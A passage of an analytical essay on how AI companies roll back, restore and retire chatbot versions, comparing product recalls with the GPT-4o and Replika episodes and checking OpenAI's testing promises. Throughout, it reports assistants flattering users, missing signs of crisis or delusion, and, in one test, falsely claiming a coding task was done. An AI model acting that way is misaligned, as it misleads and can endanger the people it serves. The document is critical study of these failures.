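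A carmaker has to persuade owners to bring their cars in, whereas OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. A rollback therefore has a nearly perfect repair rate, but it repairs only the assistant. The bakery owner from the earlier example would still have her lease. A closer equivalent of a recall's repair rate would be the share of affected users who have learned that the advice they received may have been bad. No AI company is known to have published this figure.

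### Four repairs

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson. The company recalled about 31 million bottles and brought the capsules back within weeks in packaging with three seals. Tylenol's market share fell from more than a third to less than a tenth, then recovered most of the loss in about a year.

The seals made the repair visible, so shoppers could check it in a few seconds without having to believe anything Johnson & Johnson said. The public could also see the company as a victim, a rare advantage, because a criminal had caused the deaths. The seals reassured people, but they did not prevent another death in 1986, when a woman took poisoned Tylenol capsules. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling over-the-counter capsules.

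An AI company that adds a visible version number or a "less flattery" switch could have the same problem. Users would see that something had changed and might assume too readily that the change had worked.

In 2016, Samsung started recalling the Galaxy Note 7 two weeks after its release because some batteries were catching fire. Mafael and colleagues cite Samsung's offer to replace the phones as an example of a full remedy, in contrast to Apple, which angered customers by charging them to fix iPhone batteries. Samsung blamed batteries from one supplier and sent out replacement phones with batteries from another. Some of the replacements also caught fire, and Samsung stopped making the phone in October.

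Samsung then brought in outside specialists and tested about 200,000 phones. In January 2017, it reported that the two suppliers' batteries had failed for different reasons. The original diagnosis was right about the first battery but did not show that the second was safe. Samsung needed to test the replacement as thoroughly as a new product. OpenAI took a similar risk when it restored a version of GPT-4o that it had not tested for sycophancy.

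Samsung survived the second failure. It published a list of eight battery checks for future phones, and in 2017 it reported record early orders for the Note 8. Those buyers could consult the findings of outside inspectors, but many were loyal customers who might have returned anyway.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals worldwide. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the computers could no longer start properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

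Some customers had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's software, but this didn't protect them because the fault was in a separate file of instructions for detecting threats. CrowdStrike sent those files to everyone at once. It promised to release them in stages and let customers decide when to install them. Someone who selects an older version of an assistant's model could have the same problem, because the assistant's developer can still change the system prompt or memory.

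CrowdStrike later reported a gross retention rate of 97%, meaning it had lost very little of its subscription revenue from existing customers. This may not mean that customers trusted the company again, because a large organization cannot easily replace its security software, and CrowdStrike had offered customers extra products and flexible terms after the failure.

In May 2024, Sonos replaced the app that controls its wireless speakers. The new app was unreliable for many customers and lacked familiar features, such as sleep timers. People asked for the old one back. In August, Patrick Spence, the chief executive, said that Sonos had considered bringing it back but that tests had shown this would make the problems worse. The company had also changed the software in its speakers and on its servers, and the old app no longer worked well with it.

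This case is the closest of the four to a personality update, because Sonos changed a product that people already owned and used every day. It also shows that a company can unintentionally lose the ability to roll back an update. An AI company could do the same by converting users' saved memories to a new format that the older model handles badly, or by reassigning the computers that ran that model. It should practice the rollback before the release, while it can still change its plans.

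In October, Sonos publicly promised to test more widely, introduce major changes gradually and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns about quality. Executives would also give up their annual bonuses unless the company improved the app and rebuilt customers' trust. The bonus promise was unusual because it could cost executives money and would be embarrassing to break, but its force depends largely on who decides whether trust has returned. Revenue for the quarter that ended in September was 16% lower than a year earlier, partly because of weak demand for home audio. Spence left in January 2025.

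### Where the analogy fails

The main measure in the recall research, whether households buy the product again, is much harder to use for an assistant. A household that bought Kraft again had presumably decided that the peanut butter was safe. Everyone agrees that peanut butter should not contain salmonella, but people disagree about how warm an assistant should be, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had won its A/B test. After a rollback, some people may leave because the assistant flattered them and others because it stopped. Usage figures look the same in both cases, so a company would have to ask people why they left.

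People disagree less about the worst behavior. Hardly anyone would defend an assistant that congratulates a person for stopping their medication. For faults like that, the recall evidence on serious hazards is a reasonable guide, and it supports a fix that requires nothing from users. The evidence is much less helpful for complaints about style, such as too many exclamation marks.

An AI assistant is also harder to inspect than a recalled product. A laboratory could test a sample for salmonella or a battery defect and draw conclusions about the rest of the batch. Outsiders can usually test an assistant only by talking to it, and they may not all get the same model or instructions. Samsung's use of outside specialists is still a good precedent, but an AI company would have to give the specialists access to the exact version it is serving and its system prompt.

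Findings about ChatGPT would also go out of date quickly. A jar of Kraft in 1998 was much the same as a jar in 1997, so good experiences with one were evidence about the next. But ChatGPT's manner can change several times within a few months. If former users took as long to return as Kraft's customers, a median of 196 days, they would probably find a different version from the one the company had restored.

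Trust in a particular version is therefore worth less than trust in how a company tests and releases every version. Astvansh and colleagues list as a possible general finding that companies are less likely to have another recall in the period after one. Companies may be learning from the first recall, but they may also be growing more reluctant to announce their faults, so a year without announced faults after a rollback is only mildly reassuring.

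Some of the recall findings are less relevant to a rollback because it happens faster. Kraft's customers had 21 weeks to get used to another brand, whereas most ChatGPT users had the earlier version back within days of the faulty release. Fading loyalty matters mainly for people who canceled and moved to a competitor. The peanut butter evidence suggests that the company should try to win them back early, before they get used to the competitor's assistant.

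Car recalls also come with legal duties that personality updates lack. In the United States, a carmaker has to report a safety defect to a federal agency and notify the owners of the affected cars. Some officials have asked AI companies to adopt recall procedures, but companies can still mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose a rollback. They could notify users without waiting for a law. OpenAI, for example, knows who used ChatGPT while the faulty version was in service, and could write to those people to suggest that they recheck any important advice from that period.

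## Dealing with users who wanted the version that was removed

A rollback reassures users who disliked an update, but some users preferred it and will be sorry to lose it. A letter asking people to recheck the advice they got from the faulty version is written as if everyone were glad it had gone.

Users who preferred the removed version may have lost something practical. A novelist who has learned how to get good plot ideas from one version has to start again with another. The loss may also be personal, because many people confide in these systems. Boles cites polling in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice.

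The two best-documented cases are the companion app Replika's removal of a feature in 2023 and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with a newer model in 2025. Neither began with an ordinary rollback. People had used both products long enough to grow attached to them, whereas OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days. Fewer people would therefore probably miss a quickly withdrawn version than these cases suggest.

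### Replika's removal and partial restoration

Replika, made by Luka, gives each user an AI companion. Roughly half of its users have had a romantic relationship with theirs, and paying subscribers could take part in erotic roleplay. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka had 20 days to meet the regulator's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

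The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for everyone, including adults outside Italy, without telling users first. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On March 24, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to their original companions, with erotic roleplay restored. The cutoff made some sense because it gave existing users back what they had lost without encouraging new users to form the same attachment. But it did not by itself keep out minors who had joined earlier. According to Boles, Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app remains banned there.

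De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The mood did not worsen this way at the same time of year in 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal was probably the cause.

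The study cannot show whether users felt better once they had their companions back, because its main data end in February. It also covers posts from around the June update, but it reports only how the mood changed at that point, not whether it had returned to its January level.

An experiment tested Luka's remedy by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine that the company had updated the app that day. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and others read that it had not changed. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a 100-point scale.

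| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion became cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion did not change | 8 | 16 |

The option to restore the old companion helped people whose companion had become cold, but they still expected to mourn far more than people whose companion had stayed the same. It also slightly upset people who had lost nothing, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. Participants only imagined these situations, and nobody used a restored companion, which might well have comforted them more than the offer did.

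### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it.

The next day, after many complaints, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. He said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By August 12, all paying users could select it, but free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it.

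OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred the model's conversational style.

By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at roughly 100,000 people. The percentage understates demand because most people who might have wanted GPT-4o could no longer select it without paying. It also doesn't measure how much each remaining user stood to lose.

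Supporters of GPT-4o had organized under the hashtag #keep4o. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and said OpenAI had not given plenty of notice. OpenAI had not promised to keep the model forever, since Altman had said in August that its future depended on usage. But 15 days is not plenty of notice for someone who has built a business or a daily routine around a model. If Altman had promised a specific number of days, users could have planned, and nobody could have argued about whether he had kept his word.

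The campaign to bring back GPT-4o continued after its retirement. In October 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, described users crowding into a Reddit question session with Altman to ask for the model back. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.

### What users said they had lost

De Freitas and other researchers compared the Replika and GPT-5 episodes in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. As Boles describes it, they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forums and 15% in the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

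The size of the Replika increase depends on how researchers measure it. The daily averages in the 2024 paper imply a rise from about 25% to 38%, which is roughly half as large. Reddit users are also more devoted than most users, and their word choice doesn't establish a clinical diagnosis.

The 33% figure for ChatGPT is also hard to interpret because it combines people's reactions to losing GPT-4o with their reactions to getting it back. It covers the 30 days after the update, and paying users had GPT-4o back within about five days. Weekly figures from the same posts might show whether the mood improved after that, which would be some of the most direct evidence available on whether restoring a version repairs the damage.

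Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined what the protesters wanted by studying 1,482 English posts that used the #keep4o hashtag on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, 27% described an emotional attachment and 6% described both. One user, who had named the model Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model was a grievance in its own right. Of the posts that mentioned losing this choice, 28% also made demands about rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief and attachment did not increase in the same way. This suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and that the company could have avoided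 that anger by leaving GPT-4o on the menu from the start.

The finding is suggestive at best. Someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already close to complaining about their rights, so the two measures may partly capture the same complaint. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* followed the hashtag for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted them by subject and by the reasons people gave. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative. The most common subject, at 15%, was OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company.

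People who post under #keep4o mostly want to keep GPT-4o, so these percentages cannot show how ordinary users felt. They do show that many campaigners had come to distrust the company while still trusting the model, and a better model would not have resolved that complaint.

Reactions also differed by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted the company or criticized how it had behaved. The sample is small and mostly from X, but a company that reads only English complaints could easily underestimate how many people are grieving.

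### Whether GPT-4o had more empathy

Many of these users said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, including one with a lonely retiree and one with a person having panic attacks, and ran each five times on every model. Software scored the 2,100 replies on a ten-point scale.

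| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger and more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. Both changes were statistically significant, but the differences in empathy were too small to distinguish from chance. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had noticed a real change but misidentified it.

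That goes further than the evidence allows. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than GPT-5, which most of the protesters were complaining about. Michael Keeman's own company makes the scoring software, and no human raters checked its scores. All three models also scored close to nine out of ten on empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear.

The software may also have measured something different from what users meant by empathy. It checked for signs that a reply recognized and reflected the person's feelings, but a user might have missed GPT-4o's jokes, its enthusiasm or its habit of agreeing. The chatbot audit described earlier found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so users may have felt understood partly because GPT-4o flattered them.

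A company should tell these users what it changed and why, rather than telling them that they imagined the change. For example, it could say, "We made the assistant less likely to agree with you." That answer is honest, though users may still dislike it.

### Keeping the old version as an option

Letting users choose the old version answers their complaint most directly. It helps both those who relied on that version for work and those who were attached to it, and it gives them back the choice they resented losing. But it is expensive, because the company has to keep running and monitoring a model that few people use. For a change of style, such as shorter answers, that cost is the main objection.

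Offering the old version as an option is much harder to defend if the company withdrew it because it was harmful. The bakery owner from the earlier example might well have chosen the flattering assistant if given the choice. Letting users choose protects them only from faults they notice, and they often don't notice flattery.

About a week before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company then restored it for paying users, but a subscription is a poor test of who can use such a model safely. OpenAI also based GPT-4o's future on usage, which may have encouraged the users most dependent on it to use it more.

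In September 2025, OpenAI tried a compromise that kept GPT-4o available for ordinary use but sent some of the riskiest conversations to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the routing described earlier could override a user's choice of model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation.

The arrangement made sense for safety, but it undermined the choice OpenAI had just restored. The people who most wanted GPT-4o often wanted it for exactly those conversations. Users in a study of companion forums described their companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". A company that does this should explain it when it restores the old version and mark every reply that comes from a different model. Otherwise users will think they have their old assistant back, then find it unreliable.

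Luka avoided part of the difficulty by limiting the old version to people who already had it. That group can only shrink, although those who remain may be the most attached. This approach works best when the company can exclude the people at risk. The Italian regulator was worried about minors, so reliable age checks might have allowed adults to keep the feature, but no similar check can identify someone who is about to become delusional.

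### Settings, notice and exported histories

Letting users adjust the new version is a cheaper remedy. OpenAI said that complaints about losing GPT-4o influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer styles such as "friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These options should satisfy people who only want a more cheerful assistant. They also let the company keep its safety improvements, as long as it checks whether the warmer settings bring back the flattery.

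Settings are less likely to satisfy someone who misses a particular model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that, according to an OpenAI developer, the company could not recreate GPT-4o's character by training it again because chance affects how each training run turns out.

In *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, Caswell (2026) found that companies hardly ever delete retired models completely, and that at least one keeps them in storage. A stored model could be brought back, but this does not help users immediately. In October 2026 a #keep4o supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights so that people could run the model themselves, comparing this to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. Publishing the weights would be a generous solution if the model were harmless, but the worst one available if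 it were harmful, because a company cannot correct or withdraw a model once other people have copies.

Some users had already begun making their own substitutes. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people using GPT-4o, which was still available through the API, to train imitations on their own computers. Removing a model from an app does not necessarily end its use, and the users most attached to it may move to versions that nobody monitors.

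Notice gives people time to finish projects and test alternatives. Naito recommends keeping both the old and new models available for a short period. OpenAI already offers something similar to workplaces and universities, which can turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Developers also had much longer than ChatGPT users to replace GPT-4o. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI would remove it from the API in January 2027, nearly a year after removing it from ChatGPT. Individuals who rely on a model for their work have much the same need for time.

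It is less clear that notice reduces grief. Posts under #keep4o peaked around the February 2026 retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance, rather than in August 2025, when OpenAI gave no transition period. But by February supporters were better organized and knew the removal was probably permanent, so the comparison cannot show that notice failed.

Exported histories help people who need old drafts, instructions or records of past decisions, but they may be less helpful for people in mourning. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) coded about 800 posts from five Reddit forums for *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a study of how people react when an AI companion changes or disappears. Users who thought the loss was reversible often tried repeatedly to rebuild the companion, for example by pasting old conversations into a new model. One had kept archives for this purpose and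 wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

Other users considered the move a success. One reported that a companion who had started on GPT was "now running in Kindroid", a rival app. Rui's owner would presumably have said this was impossible. A company can offer everyone an export, but it should not suggest that the file will bring back the old assistant.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more signs of closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. This is weak evidence that choosing the ending helps, because someone who decides to leave is probably more ready for the ending than someone whose companion disappears. The researchers propose clear endings, in which an app states that the relationship is over and reviews what the user gained from it. They designed sample screens but did not test whether such endings reduce distress.

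Some ways of retiring a model considerately don't need to be tested first. One #keep4o user wished for "a chance to say goodbye", which even a few days' notice would have allowed. OpenAI instead had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. Later, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and "I hope it dies soon". The criticism of the model may have been fair, but the post was unlikely to increase trust in the company among people who felt they were losing a friend.

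### When nobody should keep the old version

The case for removing a version from everyone is strongest when the harm is severe, the people at risk cannot recognize it, and the company cannot reliably keep them from using that version. GPT-4o came close to meeting all three conditions. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. These are allegations, and OpenAI said it retired the model because of low usage.

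In one of Keeman and Keeman's test conversations, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 out of 10 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. A person in that state would have had difficulty noticing what GPT-4o had missed.

In the same tests, GPT-4o scored 9.7 for avoiding unsafe advice in the conversation about panic attacks, while GPT-5-mini scored only 7.6. A company that removes a harmful version should make sure that it is not moving vulnerable people to a model that is worse for them in some other way.

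Removing a version suddenly can also be dangerous. Some of the people most attached to an assistant use it to cope with depression or loneliness, and the posts about mental health after both updates suggest that losing it can make them feel worse. This is a good reason to direct people to human help and to warn crisis services before the change, but it does little to justify leaving a dangerous version running, because that version may be harming the same people.

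If removing the faulty version can wait a few weeks, the company should set a firm date for the removal and explain its reason. If it can't wait, the company should remove the version immediately and tell users plainly that it is not coming back. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 relieved many people, but they also learned from it that protest could restore a model, and some were still campaigning more than a year later. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' findings suggest that hoping for this kind of return can keep people from moving on.

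The longer a company waits to remove a version, the harder it is to deal with the users who want it. Naito argues that once many people have become attached to a model, even a change made for safety feels to them like losing a companion, and making it does the company more harm. OpenAI took two attempts and six months to remove GPT-4o.

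## Making testing commitments that outsiders can check

Altman promised "plenty of notice" before GPT-4o's retirement but didn't specify how much, so OpenAI and its users could disagree about whether 15 days was enough. Promises about testing are often vague in the same way. After withdrawing an update, a company usually says it will test the next one better, but it runs its tests in private. Users can tell whether it kept that promise only if it committed to something they can observe.

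### Why companies break sincere promises

The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining between rivals, argued that a commitment is believable when the person making it would lose something by breaking it. Even a sincere promise may not hold when circumstances change. In the week after a rollback, a promise to block flattering updates is easy to make, and the company's executives may well mean it. Six months later, they may have an update that did well in its A/B test, a competitor that has just released a better model, and two testers who think something feels off. Economists call it time inconsistency when the policy that was best to announce is no longer the one the company wants to follow.

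A testing promise can become more believable without a harsher penalty if people are more likely to notice when it is broken. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking its promise and releasing an update now instead of next month, but would lose $50 million in canceled subscriptions if the public found out. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out, breaking the promise costs the company $5 million on average, which is less than it gains. If they have a 50% chance, the average cost rises to $25 million, and the company is better off keeping its promise. These figures are invented, and companies care about more than money.

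Whether outsiders can check a promise depends largely on its wording. If a company names the test it will run, people can agree on whether it did so. If it gives a date, it cannot keep saying indefinitely that the work is in progress. If it promises to publish each result, outsiders can treat a missing result as a warning.

A company can also give its executives a financial reason to keep its promises, as Sonos did by tying their bonuses to fixing its app. Even without that incentive, people can call a company a liar if it breaks a clear public promise, and in the money game described earlier, lies did more lasting damage to trust than financial losses did.

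Promises to publish the results of flattery tests also help users distinguish between companies. A company that already has a good test can easily make this promise, while a company without one would have to build it or be caught breaking the promise. Users learn very little from hearing a company say it takes sycophancy seriously, because any company can say that.

### Rewriting a vague promise

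In its long post of May 2, 2025, OpenAI said that improving its offline evaluations and A/B experiments was important and that "we're working to do this quickly". Nobody could ever show that OpenAI had broken this promise. A checkable version, with invented details, might read:

> From June 30, 2025, we will run the Flattery Test before every change to ChatGPT's default model or system prompt. An outside laboratory writes the test's 400 conversations and keeps them out of our training data. We will not release a version that flatters users in more than 6% of these conversations. On the day of each release, we will publish the result of every run. The head of Model Behavior is responsible for the release decision and will publish the reasons for any exception within seven days.

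The number of conversations matters because a bad model can pass a short test by luck. A model that flatters users 8% of the time would pass this test in about 30% of attempts with 100 conversations, and in about 8% of attempts with 400. A company that kept rerunning the test would eventually get a pass, so the promise covers the result of every run.

The clause about exceptions lets a company release an urgent update, for example to close a security hole, as long as a particular person explains the decision in public. Without the clause, the company would have to either break its promise or leave users exposed.

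A threshold may also lead the company to stop improving the assistant once it barely meets it, or to train the assistant to disagree with everyone. A second test could detect excessive disagreement by counting how often the assistant criticizes good ideas. A published test will also become outdated as people use assistants in new ways, so the company would have to revise it and score old and new models on the revised version.

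### What became of OpenAI's promises

Several other promises OpenAI made in the same post were more definite. The table compares five of them with evidence up to November 2026, mostly from the company's release notes and system cards. A system card is a report on safety tests that the company publishes when it releases a model.

| Promise, May 2025 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch | No public example of a blocked personality update, and one release despite a worse self-harm score | Unknown |
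| Add an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | No such test in the release notes for tone updates | Unknown |
| Make sycophancy tests part of the release process | Scores for GPT-5, but none in the safety results for two later default models | Partly kept |
| Announce even subtle changes | Many small changes announced, but some disclosed late or incompletely | Partly kept |
| Explain the known limitations of each update | Done in June 2025, but missing from the notes on later tone updates | Partly kept |

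OpenAI published its best evidence three months after the promises, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company ran its models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could draw out flattery, then scored the replies. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

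This was clearly better than in April, when OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test. But the card compared GPT-5 only with the latest GPT-4o and gave no score for HH, the withdrawn version. Outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement in scores came from the rollback and how much from later training.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5. That is a reasonable way to reduce flattery, but it weakens the published result because the model was trained on something like the test. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, warned that this kind of training could teach a model to flatter people without their noticing. It still called subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term. The independent audit described earlier also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so OpenAI was probably right about the direction of the change,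 though perhaps not its size.

After that, the scores became harder to find. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) included a flattery score in its safety results, although both covered default models for ChatGPT. Both reported tests of emotional reliance, but an assistant can praise a bad business plan without making the user emotionally dependent. The tests for deceiving users in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measured behavior such as falsely claiming to have finished a coding task, which is also different from flattery.

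OpenAI has apparently continued to work on sycophancy. In May 2026, Michelle Pokras, a research lead at the company, wrote that a new version had improved on it, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, but the release note for that version mentioned only changes such as readability and shorter answers. On October 29, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-6 to "reduce overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update applied to Free and Go users and people who weren't signed in, but to Plus and Pro subscribers only after they had reached their message limits.

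The October note was admirably direct, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card addendum for an update to a GPT-6 model on the same date. But readers could not tell from Pokras's post or the release note how much flattery there had been or how much remained. Eighteen months after the rollback, users still could not compare successive default models on a single sycophancy score.

OpenAI has already used stronger methods for other risks. It waited until GPT-6 Astra had finished training before building several tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In some security tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A sycophancy test built in either way would answer much of the objection to the GPT-5 score. The Astra card also has a dated log of corrections, so readers can see which claims OpenAI has changed since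 the launch. One entry corrects a set of health scores that OpenAI had measured with the wrong configuration.

### Whether bad results stop a launch

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches over bad behavior "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This is very hard for outsiders to check, because a blocked update leaves no public trace. The company could publish a yearly count of the updates it delayed, with a one-sentence reason for each.

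OpenAI's releases provide some indirect evidence. In August 2026, the company reported that its updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous default model on a self-harm test, in which simulated users tried to draw out unsafe replies over a long conversation. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments. It said it would look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

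This resembles the decision to release HH, because a reassuring result from live users again outweighed a warning from testing. In OpenAI's favor, the 2026 experiments tested for harmful replies rather than whether people liked the model, and the simulated conversations were deliberately extreme. The promise also concerned hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, so it may not have covered self-harm, which OpenAI already treated as a safety matter.

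Even so, a small live experiment can easily miss something as rare as a suicidal crisis. The release suggests that OpenAI still gives live results a lot of weight when they conflict with its other tests, though it was not clearly a broken promise.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Instant even though its score for handling requests for gore had fallen from 0.867 to 0.703, and its score for sexual content from 0.857 to 0.806. For sexual content, the company relied on an additional safeguard outside the model, which may well have been adequate. But because the company published no threshold, readers of the card cannot tell how low either score would have had to fall to stop the launch.

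OpenAI showed with GPT-6 Astra that it can create tests that can block a model's use. After a security incident involving its models, it introduced alignment tests that a model like Astra had to pass before the company's own staff could use it. The tests were a response to the risk of powerful agents acting without permission, so they are not evidence that OpenAI would stop a model that was merely flattering.

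The promise of an alpha test is hard to judge because OpenAI said it planned to let interested users try an update before launch only "in some cases." One small trial would satisfy that wording, and if OpenAI held none, it could say that no suitable case had come up.

### Changes that users had to discover

OpenAI has announced some very small changes since May 2025. Ten days after the promise, it reported adjusting GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would call the image generator at the right time, though hardly anyone would have complained if it had not announced this.

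OpenAI was slower to disclose some changes that users were more likely to notice. On January 10, 2026, it shortened one of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings by mistake and two others on purpose. None of these changes appeared in the release notes until February 4, 25 days later.

The release notes are also incomplete, with no entry for June. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* reported a further change to GPT-5.5 Instant after the one in late May, and the August system card refers to a June update. OpenAI had not hidden the change, since the press knew about it, but a user who followed only the release notes would have missed it.

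The most serious dispute concerned OpenAI's routing of sensitive messages to other models. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI had announced this routing only for messages that showed signs of acute distress. On September 27, a user reported on X that ChatGPT was silently redirecting a wider range of messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by Lex, set out the evidence, including technical data from the service. The Decoder reported that even harmless personal remarks and questions about the assistant's persona could cause a switch.

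Turley replied the next day, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that OpenAI had started testing the system for "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. He added that the router worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users with no reason to suspect a switch would not have thought to ask.

Many subscribers were furious because they had paid to choose their model and could not turn the router off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu of models "basically UI theater". *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had given itself 120 days to improve its new protections. Routing first appeared in the model release notes on October 3.

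A person who mentions a bad day and gets an unusually stiff reply has experienced a change in the assistant's manner, whether the model was updated or a router chose a different one. OpenAI could still argue that it kept its word, because it had promised to announce updates to "the models in ChatGPT" and a router only chooses between models. It had also announced a version of the routing system beforehand. A better promise would cover any change to the model that answers, its instructions or its default settings, and would require a new announcement whenever the company widens the scope of a change.

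OpenAI also sometimes published evidence late. It launched a new version of GPT-5 Instant on October 3, 2025, but didn't release test results comparing it with the old version until October 27. The results were detailed, and more than 170 mental health experts had helped with the work.

OpenAI at first kept its promise to explain known limitations. In June 2025, it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice might reduce audio quality and occasionally produce sounds resembling advertisements. But the release notes for the 2026 tone updates described only benefits. Most of OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) did the same, saying the model now offered "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". Readers had to follow a link to the system card to learn about the worse self-harm result. These omissions matter because they were in announcements of personality updates,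 and OpenAI had made the promise after a personality update failed.

### Anthropic's promises of April 2026

In its postmortem on Claude Code, Anthropic promised more specific procedures than OpenAI had. It said it would test every change to the system prompt and examine the effect of each line. It would gradually release any change that might make Claude less intelligent and add a soak period, in which the company observes the change in use before rolling it out further.

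| Promise, April 2026 | What outsiders would need to check it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change | Results listed beside each change | Unknown |
| Use soak periods for changes that might reduce intelligence | The length of each period and what would end it early | Unknown |
| Release those changes gradually | The share of users at each step, with dates | Unknown |
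| Reset subscribers' usage limits | Their own accounts | Kept |

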